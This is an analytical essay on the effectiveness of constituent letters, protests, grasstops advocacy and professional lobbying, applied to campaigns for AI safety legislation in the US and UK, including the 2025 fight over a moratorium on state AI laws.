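| 20 letters | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| 200 letters | 3.44 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Different wording | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Similar wording | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| From constituents | 2.92 | 2.53 | 2.23 |
| From employees of a large local company | 3.00 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
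| From members of a citizens' group | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.94 |

Most of the increase came from going from 2 letters to 20. Going from 20 to 200 made aides somewhat more likely to mention the letters, but did not produce a statistically detectable increase in the weight they gave them in their advice. Similar wording lowered both scores by about half a point, roughly as much as cutting the number of letters from 20 to 2 lowered the score for weight. The sample was small and the aides were answering about an imaginary bill, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

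Letters from people who identified themselves as members of a citizens' group did worse on all three measures than letters from people who only said they were constituents. Letters from employees of a large local company did best. Ohio supporters of AI safety laws should probably write as nurses or parents from Dayton and leave out the name of the group that asked them to write. AI companies can use the same method, since data-centre operators also have employees in legislators' districts.

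Form mail has little influence because it now takes so little effort to generate. Staff used to treat a full mailbag as a sign that voters cared, since filling one took an advocacy group a lot of work. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) argues that new technology has removed most of that work, so staff no longer have that reason to treat volume as a signal. In the foundation's survey, 53% of staff believed that most identical messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval. One chief of staff told Henderson and colleagues about replying to a constituent who then insisted they had never written.

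AI makes the problem worse because a language model can word each of 10,000 messages differently. An aide who knows this will have less reason to trust an individually worded email. Constituents who visit in person are still hard to fake, so I expect visits to become more valuable as aides discount written messages.

Preparation also matters. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) reports that 91% of congressional staff find it helpful to hear how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% often receive that information. 12% described the typical constituent they meet as very prepared. The foundation then gave food-bank advocates 40 hours of training over four months, and 97% of the staff who met them called them very prepared. The foundation did not measure whether the training changed any votes.

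### From state legislatures to Congress

Members of Congress hear from far more people than state legislators do. *Writing Your Representatives* cites 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical member in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 now, though the 3,000 figure has no clear primary source. Neblo's estimate gives a similar result. If a House district has 600,000 adults and one in seven makes contact once a year, the office receives about 1,650 contacts a week. The 22 calls that were enough in Michigan would be around 1% of that.

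AI is also better known than school bullying policy was in 2011. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on issues that get more publicity or divide the parties. The 2017 fight over the Affordable Care Act was highly publicized and divided the parties. One chief of staff told Henderson and colleagues that most of the constituents who contacted his office opposed the Republican repeal bill. That July, only three of the 52 Republican senators voted against the last version, which was enough to defeat it. In the Senate that convenes in January 2027, an AI safety bill would need votes from at least four Republicans, even if every Democrat supported it.

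The parties have not yet settled into opposing positions on AI safety, so calls may work better on this issue than they did on health care. If the full Michigan effect held for the 44 Republicans in the new Senate, calls would win about five of their votes (0.12 × 44), one more than the four needed to end a filibuster. At a quarter of that effect, calls would win about one. Even these figures may be too high, because the Michigan effect probably came from legislators who were close to undecided, unlike a senator who has promised the White House a no vote.

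*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing one outcome in Congress takes 2.2 million messages, with a 90% range from 810,000 to 17 million. The comparable figure for Michigan is 17,000. The paper starts from the two experiments on constituent contact, reduces their effects to be cautious, and uses voting records to work out how often a small shift would change the result. For Congress, it then scales up for the country's population and doubles the number of messages because Congress gets more attention.

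The 2.2 million is an average number of messages per changed vote, based on small changes in the odds, so 19,000 messages would give roughly a 1% chance of changing a vote. It assumes that every message adds about the same amount, which the Michigan calls and the staff experiment both contradict. If twenty individually written letters have most of the effect of two hundred, a campaign should spread its letters across as many offices as possible. Sending twenty to each of the 435 House offices would take 8,700 letters, so about one in seven signers of the imaginary petition would have to write.

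No experiment has shown that twenty letters would change a vote in Congress. The letters might only get the bill onto the agenda of a weekly staff meeting, but that would still be useful when a committee chair can kill the bill by ignoring it.

### What protests can change

Protests are harder to study than phone calls because nobody can assign them at random. A large rally may change local opinion, or it may happen where opinion was already changing. Andreas Madestam and three co-authors used the weather to separate these possibilities in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), a study of the conservative Tea Party movement's rallies across the country on 15 April 2009.

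Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day is unrelated to how conservative a county is, after adjusting for how often it rains there at that time of year. Suppose two similar counties planned rallies, and 1,000 people came in the dry county but only 600 in the rainy one. If the dry county later cast 4,000 more Republican votes, each of the 400 extra protesters would account for about ten of those votes.

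The study found that places with good weather on the day of the protests had stronger local Tea Party organisations afterwards and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms, around seven to fourteen for each extra protester. Their representatives also voted more conservatively in Congress. The method fails if rain that day affected later votes other than by reducing protest attendance, but it is hard to see how else one afternoon's rain could matter eighteen months later.

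The votes came through the organisations that grew out of the rallies and through a party that welcomed them. A movement for AI safety law could build similar organisations but would struggle more to work through a single party, since it needs votes from both and can't just tell its supporters to vote Republican or Democratic.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, led to more news coverage of civil rights and more speeches about it in Congress. The Democratic presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in nearby counties. Violence by protesters moved coverage towards crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests shifted 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough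 to decide that year's election.

Both studies measured a change in votes or attention, and neither tracked a particular bill through Congress to the president. Civil rights protesters could also show the cameras a visible injustice, while people protesting a mostly future danger have nothing comparable to show.

### The 3.5% figure

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or secede, and found that none had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Activists often cite this finding to say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth identified two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and pointed out that most successful nonviolent campaigns never got that large.

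If 3.5% of the US population, about 12 million people, protested on the same day, Congress would certainly notice, but nothing in Chenoweth's data suggests it would pass a statute. Governments fall when soldiers, police and civil servants stop obeying them, whereas a senator can filibuster a bill without anyone's obedience as long as 40 colleagues agree. Campaigns that reach 3.5% are also rare and were probably close to winning already, so their size may be a result of success as much as a cause.

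### Turnout at AI protests

AI protests have been tiny compared with the Tea Party's, which brought out hundreds of thousands of people on a single day. In February 2026 a couple of hundred people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to MIT Technology Review. The organisers, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, billed it as the largest protest of its kind yet. A march between AI companies' offices in San Francisco the following month drew about 200.

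Even at fourteen votes per protester, 200 marchers would bring in only 2,800 votes, and in San Francisco those votes would go to Democrats who would win anyway. Londoners can't vote in congressional elections. Protests in Washington are closer to legislators, but an aide will log a marcher's opinion only if the marcher also contacts the office and lives in the legislator's district or state.

The AI groups also ask supporters to contact legislators. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, asked its newsletter readers to act against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and ControlAI, another advocacy group, has a web page for writing to representatives. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, ControlAI's form letter expressed general concern about extinction and did not mention a bill. The callers in Michigan asked for a yes vote on a specific bill,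 so the office could count the requests.

The total number of messages sent is therefore a poor measure of what these groups achieve. Better measures would be how many offices heard from at least twenty constituents in their own words about the same bill, and how many received a visit. Two hundred people are too few for an impressive march, but in groups of four they could hold meetings in 50 congressional districts.

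## What trusted individuals and professional lobbyists do

Grasstops advocacy is persuasion by a few people whom an official already trusts or needs, such as her bishop, the owner of the largest factory in her district, or a donor to her last campaign. A legislator would listen to them differently than to four constituents who meet her in her district office, whom she has probably never seen before. Inside lobbying is direct work with legislators and their staff by professional advocates, who get meetings because they know the subject and can be useful.

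Both methods suit a bill that is only a few votes short. A dozen well-chosen people might persuade the four Republican senators needed to end a filibuster, even where a petition with a million signatures would fail.

### Telling them apart

An official listens to a grasstops advocate because of who he is, to a lobbyist because of what the lobbyist knows or can do for her, and to a grassroots campaign because of how many constituents took the trouble to contact her.

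Suppose a lobbying firm flies a pastor to Washington to talk to his senator about AI. If she knows him, or if thousands of her voters attend his church, this is grasstops advocacy, and the firm has only paid for his travel. If she has never heard of him and he is reading from the firm's notes, he is acting as a lobbyist.

Lobbyists often look for the right person to send to a legislator. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from a House leadership aide, about the fight over normal trade relations with China. Staff asked undecided members what would help them decide. If a member wanted to hear from people from China, staff tried to arrange a meeting with the dissident Wei Jingsheng.

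A Nobel laureate's open letter about AI is usually just publicity, because it is addressed to everybody. It becomes grasstops advocacy if the laureate takes it to a senator who has relied on her advice before or who represents the state where she has her laboratory. Lobbyists can also use her reputation by citing the letter in their own meetings, but then she isn't persuading anyone herself.

Paid campaigns that present themselves as grassroots are the hardest to classify. Around 1999, telephone companies campaigned to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills. They paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to sign letters and appear at press conferences. One member of the coalition told Baumgartner and colleagues that they had to "put a human face on this". But the groups did want the tax abolished, and their members would have saved money.

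A paid campaign can reasonably be called genuine if the people involved hold the view themselves and would still speak up if they knew who was paying. The Michigan callers in the anti-bullying experiment meet that standard, even though a consulting firm recruited them. A campaign that sends letters in people's names without telling them does not. Outsiders often can't check, because the spending reports required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act leave out efforts to get citizens to contact Congress, which the law doesn't count as lobbying.

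### Lobbying as help for allies

Since the 1960s, researchers have found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. That seems odd if lobbyists mainly buy votes or change minds, as most people imagine. The prices are also too low for vote buying to be a good explanation. One study estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by giving an extra $180.

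Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued instead that lobbying lets legislators do more about their opinions but doesn't change those opinions. A legislator who wants to do more than vote has to draft amendments, negotiate and recruit colleagues, but her office covers dozens of subjects and never has enough time. A lobbyist with one subject and plenty of time can give her policy analysis, news of which colleagues are wavering, and help with tasks such as drafting a speech.

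Lobbyists do best by helping their strongest allies, because an office spreads the time they save it across all its priorities. For example, an office might have 40 hours a week for legislation and spend four of them on AI. If a lobbyist saves it ten hours of work and its priorities don't change, it will spend only one of those hours on AI. An office that spends half its time on AI would spend five. Allies who are committee chairs or party leaders are especially worth helping, because they can get more done with each hour.

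Lobbyists do even better when their help depends on the legislator's own effort. Hall and Deardorff compare this kind of help to a matching grant. If a lobbyist works an hour for every hour an aide spends on an AI amendment, the aide gets twice as much done per hour on AI and has a reason to put off other work.

The theory explains why think tanks with no members and no campaign money still get meetings. But Hall and Deardorff built it to fit patterns that other researchers had already found, so matching those patterns is weaker evidence than passing a new test would be. Hall and Miler (2008) extended the theory to the oversight of federal agencies, arguing that lobbyists subsidise legislators who challenge an agency's decisions. Legislators would need the same kind of help after an AI safety law passed, because few congressional offices could work out on their own whether the Commerce Department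 was enforcing the law properly.

The theory is discouraging for a group with no allies in the legislature, which could write an excellent bill and find nobody to introduce it. Giving the bill to undecided legislators would mostly be wasted effort, since they have little reason to spend time on it. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind only when her preference is weak, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. A new cause rarely meets these conditions because it rarely gets as far as a vote.

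A group with no allies in Congress can start with legislators whose existing concerns give them a reason to support its policy. A member who worries about biological weapons may want mandatory tests of AI models without having any view on superintelligence. If there are no such legislators, the group needs constituents or trusted individuals to win its first allies. AI safety groups in Washington already have allies, since the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have sponsors in both parties. These groups would probably achieve more by spending another week drafting for Lori Trahan's or Nathaniel Moran's office than by meeting again with a committed opponent.

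### How often lobbying changes policy

Studies of lobbying often concentrate on famous fights, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they are. Baumgartner and colleagues instead chose issues at random. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, weighted by how much they lobbied, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

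Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. After four years, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Lobbying on 62 of the issues went on for at least six years, so a group that plans for a single Congress will probably run out of money before its issue is decided.

The side with more resources won about half the time.

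| Resource | Issues won by the side with more of it | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders or senior agency officials as allies | 56% | 55 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| White House or party leaders as allies | 45% | 31 |

None of these figures differs significantly from 50%. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The figure for members is as weak as the one for money, which is a reason to doubt that a large movement would win by size alone.

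But with only 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the side that spends more could really win 60% of the time. Baumgartner and colleagues treat a 60–40 split as the least one would expect if money bought influence, and their data can't rule that out.

They also give reasons money could matter without showing up in the table. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, as they did on the phone tax, and a rich side tends to provoke rich opponents. Existing policy may already favour the people who won earlier fights. Some causes never get a lobbyist, so they never entered the sample. As the Cato Institute noted in its review of the book, money lets a group take part in a policy fight but doesn't ensure that it wins.

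Nearly 100 groups supported the phone companies, nobody organised against them, and in May 2000 the House passed their repeal bill with only two members opposed. But Senate leaders had other priorities. In October supporters tried to pass the repeal as part of a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and the proposal died in committee.

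On AI, this inertia in Congress helps companies that oppose binding federal rules, but it hurts those that want a federal law to override state laws, as the failed moratorium on state AI laws showed.

### What donors get

Campaign contributions may be more useful for getting a meeting than for winning a vote. Their effect on access is hard to measure from ordinary records, because donors tend to give to politicians who would have met them anyway. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided this problem by using an experiment.

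In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action wanted more sponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, to request a meeting in each district with about a dozen CREDO members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. CREDO called them "local campaign donors" in a random third of the emails and "local constituents" in the rest. It never said that they had given to the representative it was emailing.

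| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but the people they met were more senior. The exact ratio is very uncertain because the 12.5% is eight offices out of 64 and the 2.4% is three out of 127, but a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

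The experiment covered one organization, one party and one bill. It also can't show that better access changed policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at equal rates in the two experimental groups, and the House never voted on it. Some offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO was serious rather than as a hint about money.

Even so, changing a few words in an email took very little effort. AI safety groups could do the same, but only for members who have given to campaigns. A movement that relies on those members for access will tend to send the same few people to every meeting.

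### The companies' lobbyists

The best-known AI companies employ far more people to lobby Congress than the safety groups do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) quotes lobbyist counts for four companies in 2024. The table lists them alongside ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group. Green-Lowe, the Center's director, says it held 406 congressional meetings in under two years.

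| Organisation | People | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 126 federal lobbyists | 2024 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 90 federal lobbyists | 2024 |
| Meta | 65 federal lobbyists | 2024 |
| OpenAI | 18 federal lobbyists | 2024 |
| Center for AI Policy | At most 10 staff, in all roles | 2023–2025 |
| ControlAI | About 1.2 full-time staff briefing Congress | Mid-2025 to spring 2026 |

The four companies had 299 lobbyists between them. Amazon's lobbyists also work on taxes, labour and other issues, so OpenAI's 18 is a better guide to how many people a company hires to work mainly on AI. These figures are two years old, and Congress has paid far more attention to AI since then.

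Companies also have the advantage of knowing things nobody else does, and they can demonstrate models that safety groups don't have. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic also gave the committee a closed-door demonstration of its Mythos model finding flaws in software, CyberScoop reported.

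This is a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, and it can influence what legislators think the problem is. A committee aide told CyberScoop that the demonstration showed how urgently federal agencies need access to the best American models. Someone from a safety group might have concluded instead that the country needs a law on who may release such models.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tested how far a few people can get by asking for meetings. It began briefing British politicians in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians in person and 14 to their staff. About 42% of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

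ControlAI asked each politician to sign a short statement citing warnings from Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs about the risk of extinction. Signatories call superintelligence a threat to national and global security and ask Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI now calls for a ban, which the statement does not include. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

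*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. About three full-time staff did the work. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they had a meeting, 48.5% later signed. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, so their praise of the campaign deserves some caution. But Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 supporters in July. It named Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as the campaign's leader.

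The briefings seem to contradict the subsidy theory, because ControlAI briefed people who had no position and persuaded about half of them. Many may never have thought about superintelligence, and so had no opinion to overcome. It may also be that a backbencher gives up very little by signing. The theory is about legislators who spend hours on an issue, and far fewer have done that.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment with ControlAI's help that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. He then introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had written. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills like this, which individual members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law.

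Politicians also recruited each other. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, existing supporters began to make introductions. At a 48.5% success rate, 160 meetings would account for fewer than 80 of the 125 signatures, so dozens of politicians must have signed without a briefing. The signature count gives no evidence for García Martínez's claim that the message is spreading ever faster. ControlAI had more than 100 signatures by February and 125 in early May, and Fortune was still reporting "more than 125" at the end of July.

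British supporters on ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which directly won an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. This comparison slightly understates the emails' effect, since some probably made it easier to get a meeting.

Signatures from backbenchers are also easier to get than action by ministers, who decide what the government does. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Most were with the industry or its supporters, and about one was with ControlAI.

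In the United States, ControlAI's 1.2 staff briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months. ControlAI says it had also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials by June 2026. The messages asked for a law to prohibit superintelligence, although Congress had no such bill until September. ControlAI's summary of its American work mentions no signatories.

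### Which should come first

The table compares the three methods. Some of the entries are judgements, because nobody has run an experiment that pits one method against another.

| | Grassroots | Grasstops | Inside lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High: organisers, local groups and years of recruiting | Low in money, but the campaign must know the right people | Salaries for a few specialists |
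| Speed | Slow to build, fast once members exist | Days or weeks if the relationship exists | Months to win the first supporters |
| What it can win | Attention, a hearing, some votes | A meeting with the legislator, an undecided vote | Wording, amendments, more effort from allies |
| How it fails | Form letters, or so few calls that the issue looks unimportant | The person has other priorities or loses the official's trust | There is no ally to help, or opponents feel no pressure |
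| How long it lasts | As long as members will act again | Until the person or the official moves on | Until allies lose their seats, unless the wording is already law |

Lobbyists can lose inside support quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group founded by party insiders, had more than 130 Conservative MPs at its peak but 49 after the 2024 election. American lobbyists face a similar loss in January, when Democrats replace Republican committee chairs.

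Friends of the Earth combined the methods in its Big Ask campaign for a British climate law. From 2005 it persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, while ten to twenty of its staff lobbied Parliament. About 412 MPs signed a supporting motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. ControlAI has collected signatures faster and with far fewer people, but it started with a much less familiar issue and has not yet won a law.

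According to Hall and Deardorff's summary of Ken Kollman's 1998 book on outside lobbying, professional lobbyists turn to the public to show legislators that constituents care about an issue, and to make more constituents care. Hall and Deardorff add that the effect depends on the legislator. A supporter will work harder, an undecided member may change sides, and a firm opponent may still vote no but do less to stop the bill. For example, a senator who dislikes the FRONTIER Act might decline to lead the filibuster against it.

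Kollman's account implies that a campaign should go to the public first when its policy is popular and legislators don't realise how much voters care. Mandatory safety standards are popular enough, but few people would change their vote over them. If organisers ask supporters to call and a legislator's office gets three calls, its staff will conclude that the issue can wait.

Inside lobbying should come first when there is no bill, because constituents have nothing specific to request and nobody in Congress is ready to use their support. Grasstops advocacy should come first when a few known legislators will decide the outcome and early support would be risky for them. A Republican senator is more likely to take that risk if a sheriff or hospital director she trusts has already asked her to.

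Lobbyists can start work immediately on the FRONTIER Act's disputed wording about state laws, while organisers look for people the undecided Republicans trust. Mass calls would be most useful a few weeks before a committee markup, when callers can give a bill number and ask for a yes vote on a particular day.

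## What public campaigns on AI have changed since 2023

Campaigners have used calls, letters, trusted allies and lobbyists in several fights over AI law, and their side has won some of them. Those wins don't prove that the campaigns caused the results. We can estimate a campaign's effect by looking at who made the decision, what pressure reached them, what they said moved them, and what would probably have happened without the campaign.

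Any account of what would have happened without the campaigns is partly a guess. Politicians' explanations of their votes are of limited help, because they would rather credit constituents, such as worried parents, than media figures, such as podcast hosts. Advocacy groups have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since they raise money on their victories. Statements from the losing side are more useful because defeated lobbyists have little reason to exaggerate their opponents' influence.

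In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The decision was up to the companies, and none of them paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July.

### California and New York

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a bill called SB 1047. It would have made developers of the most expensive models follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in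 August.

After the bill won every vote in the legislature, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Supporters had polls showing that most Californians wanted the bill, but Newsom couldn't run for governor again, and few voters were choosing candidates based on their positions on AI. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it hasn't overridden any governor's veto in more than four decades.

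OpenAI used California's SB 1047 as an argument when it lobbied for a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, according to The Verge's *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) cited the duty to explain those plans as one reason California had gone further on AI than any other state. But SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement, and Anthropic had endorsed it before Newsom signed.

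The campaign for SB 1047 probably helped bring about SB 53. Newsom announced a group of academic advisers on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Without a bill to veto, Newsom would have had less reason to ask for advice. But the advisers, and what the companies would tolerate, shaped the content of the law more than public pressure did.

New York's legislature passed its own frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that an industry group, the Software and Information Industry Association, had urged lawmakers to withdraw it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, and only after its sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores (by then a candidate for Congress), agreed to bring it closer to California's. The agreement cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million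 and dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul presented the result as a shared standard for the two states, and she would have found it harder to sign if California had not gone first.

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states, so neither campaign needed Republican votes. Each state's governor still decided how strong the law would be.

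### The 99–1 vote

The idea for a moratorium on state AI laws came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank. House Republicans put a ten-year version into the budget bill that they narrowly passed on 22 May 2025. This kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans, with 53 seats, could pass it without Democrats. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

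Senate rules keep matters unrelated to the budget out of budget reconciliation bills, so Ted Cruz tied the moratorium on state AI laws to broadband grants. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired, because opponents could warn that the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk. This gave senators from rural states a reason to object that had little to do with AI.

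A handful of Republican senators would decide whether the moratorium was struck. If all 47 Democrats voted to strike it, four Republicans would have to join them, according to Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025). Six groups pressured those Republican senators in different ways.

| Who | What they did | How many |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Letter to Congress in May | About 40, from both parties |
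| Petition signers | Asked the Senate to strike the moratorium | More than 60,000 by 17 June |
| Republican governors | Letter to Senate and House leaders in June | 17 |
| Child-safety and allied groups | Letter against the compromise wording | 130 organisations |
| Songwriters | Letter to senators on 30 June | One association |
| Viewers of Steve Bannon's *War Room* | Calls and messages to their senators on 30 June | About 3,000 people |

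The governors' letter carried weight because it came from Republican allies. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Donald Trump's press secretary, led the signatories, and they praised the rest of the bill, according to *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office. Their 17 states had 32 of the 53 Republican senators. The letter made the ten-year moratorium hard to defend, but Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that on the morning of 30 June, after the letter had been sent, there still seemed to be enough votes for a shorter one.

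The attorneys general had objected six weeks earlier, and Tennessee's had direct access to Marsha Blackburn, the senator who mattered most. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the moratorium's loudest critic in her party. On 18 June she joined Maria Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington for an online discussion of what the states would lose, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

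On 29 June Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium that would exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Nashville's country music industry had championed the act to stop AI from copying singers' voices without consent. The exemptions suggest that the two senators took the objections of child safety advocates and musicians seriously, but the musicians didn't accept the deal. McAnally (2025), writing for the Songwriters of North America, told senators that the compromise still stripped states of the freedom to legislate on AI.

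Child-safety groups pointed out that the exemptions protected a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and that a company could claim almost any rule did so. Blackburn later gave this flaw as her reason for reversing her position. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, thought that a letter from 130 organisations about the clause had probably caused her reversal (*A view from DC*). Cruz wouldn't remove the clause. On the evening of 30 June, Blackburn said the provision could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

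Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, give a different account. They spent that day urging *War Room* viewers to call the Senate, and Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. That averages 90 per senator, far less than a House office handles in a week but about four times the 22 calls that were enough in Michigan. Bannon also called Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she left the deal. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists, who had been counting votes all day, credited the two men with the result. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

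Both accounts could be right, with the child-safety groups giving Blackburn an objection she could defend in public and Bannon making it safer for her to break with Cruz. Her vote and those of Josh Hawley and Rand Paul brought the Senate to a tie, and Susan Collins of Maine added a fourth Republican vote. Davis had urged Trump to stay neutral, and Trump never made the statement the moratorium's supporters hoped for. By 4 a.m. even Cruz was voting to strike his proposal.

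The 99–1 vote makes the victory look more secure than it was, because some 48 Republicans joined once the moratorium could no longer be saved. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A public endorsement from Trump at midnight might have rescued it. Without organised opposition, a five-year moratorium would probably have become law, since Republican leaders in both chambers backed it.

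The petition is the part of the campaign that is hardest to credit with the result. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) describes a joint effort with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others, which averaged 1,200 names per state. Neither Blackburn nor the staffers and lobbyists who explained the result mentioned it. It may still have given the organisers people they could ask to make phone calls two weeks later.

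Few of the winners talked about loss of control over AI. The governors wrote about states' powers, the parents about chatbots that harm children, and the songwriters about their livelihoods. Thierer, who was on the losing side, thought hostility to the big technology companies had decided the vote, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The vote still had a large effect on frontier safety because it left California free to pass SB 53 three months later.

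### The defence bill and the executive order

Trump, who had at first stayed neutral, asked Congress in November 2025 to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill or a separate one. Opponents quickly regrouped. A group of 36 state attorneys general sent a new letter (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025), and more than 200 state legislators sent another, The Washington Stand reported. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose any such language in the defence bill.

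On 2 December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, gave up on using the defence bill to preempt state AI laws, saying it "wasn't the best place for this to fit" (Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025)). Americans for Responsible Innovation credited a coalition of parents, faith leaders, unions and state lawmakers with getting the proposal dropped, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

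The coalition deserves less credit this time. A defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have needed Democrats, who had voted unanimously against the moratorium in July. Even without the calls, Scalise had good reason to drop a clause that could have delayed military funding. Objections from Republican governors probably sped up his decision.

Nine days later Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money. An order can't override a state law by itself. But a president can sign one without Congress, so opponents who had twice beaten the moratorium there had no vote to influence. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable", and Ron DeSantis of Florida said his state would go on regulating, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues,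 2026).

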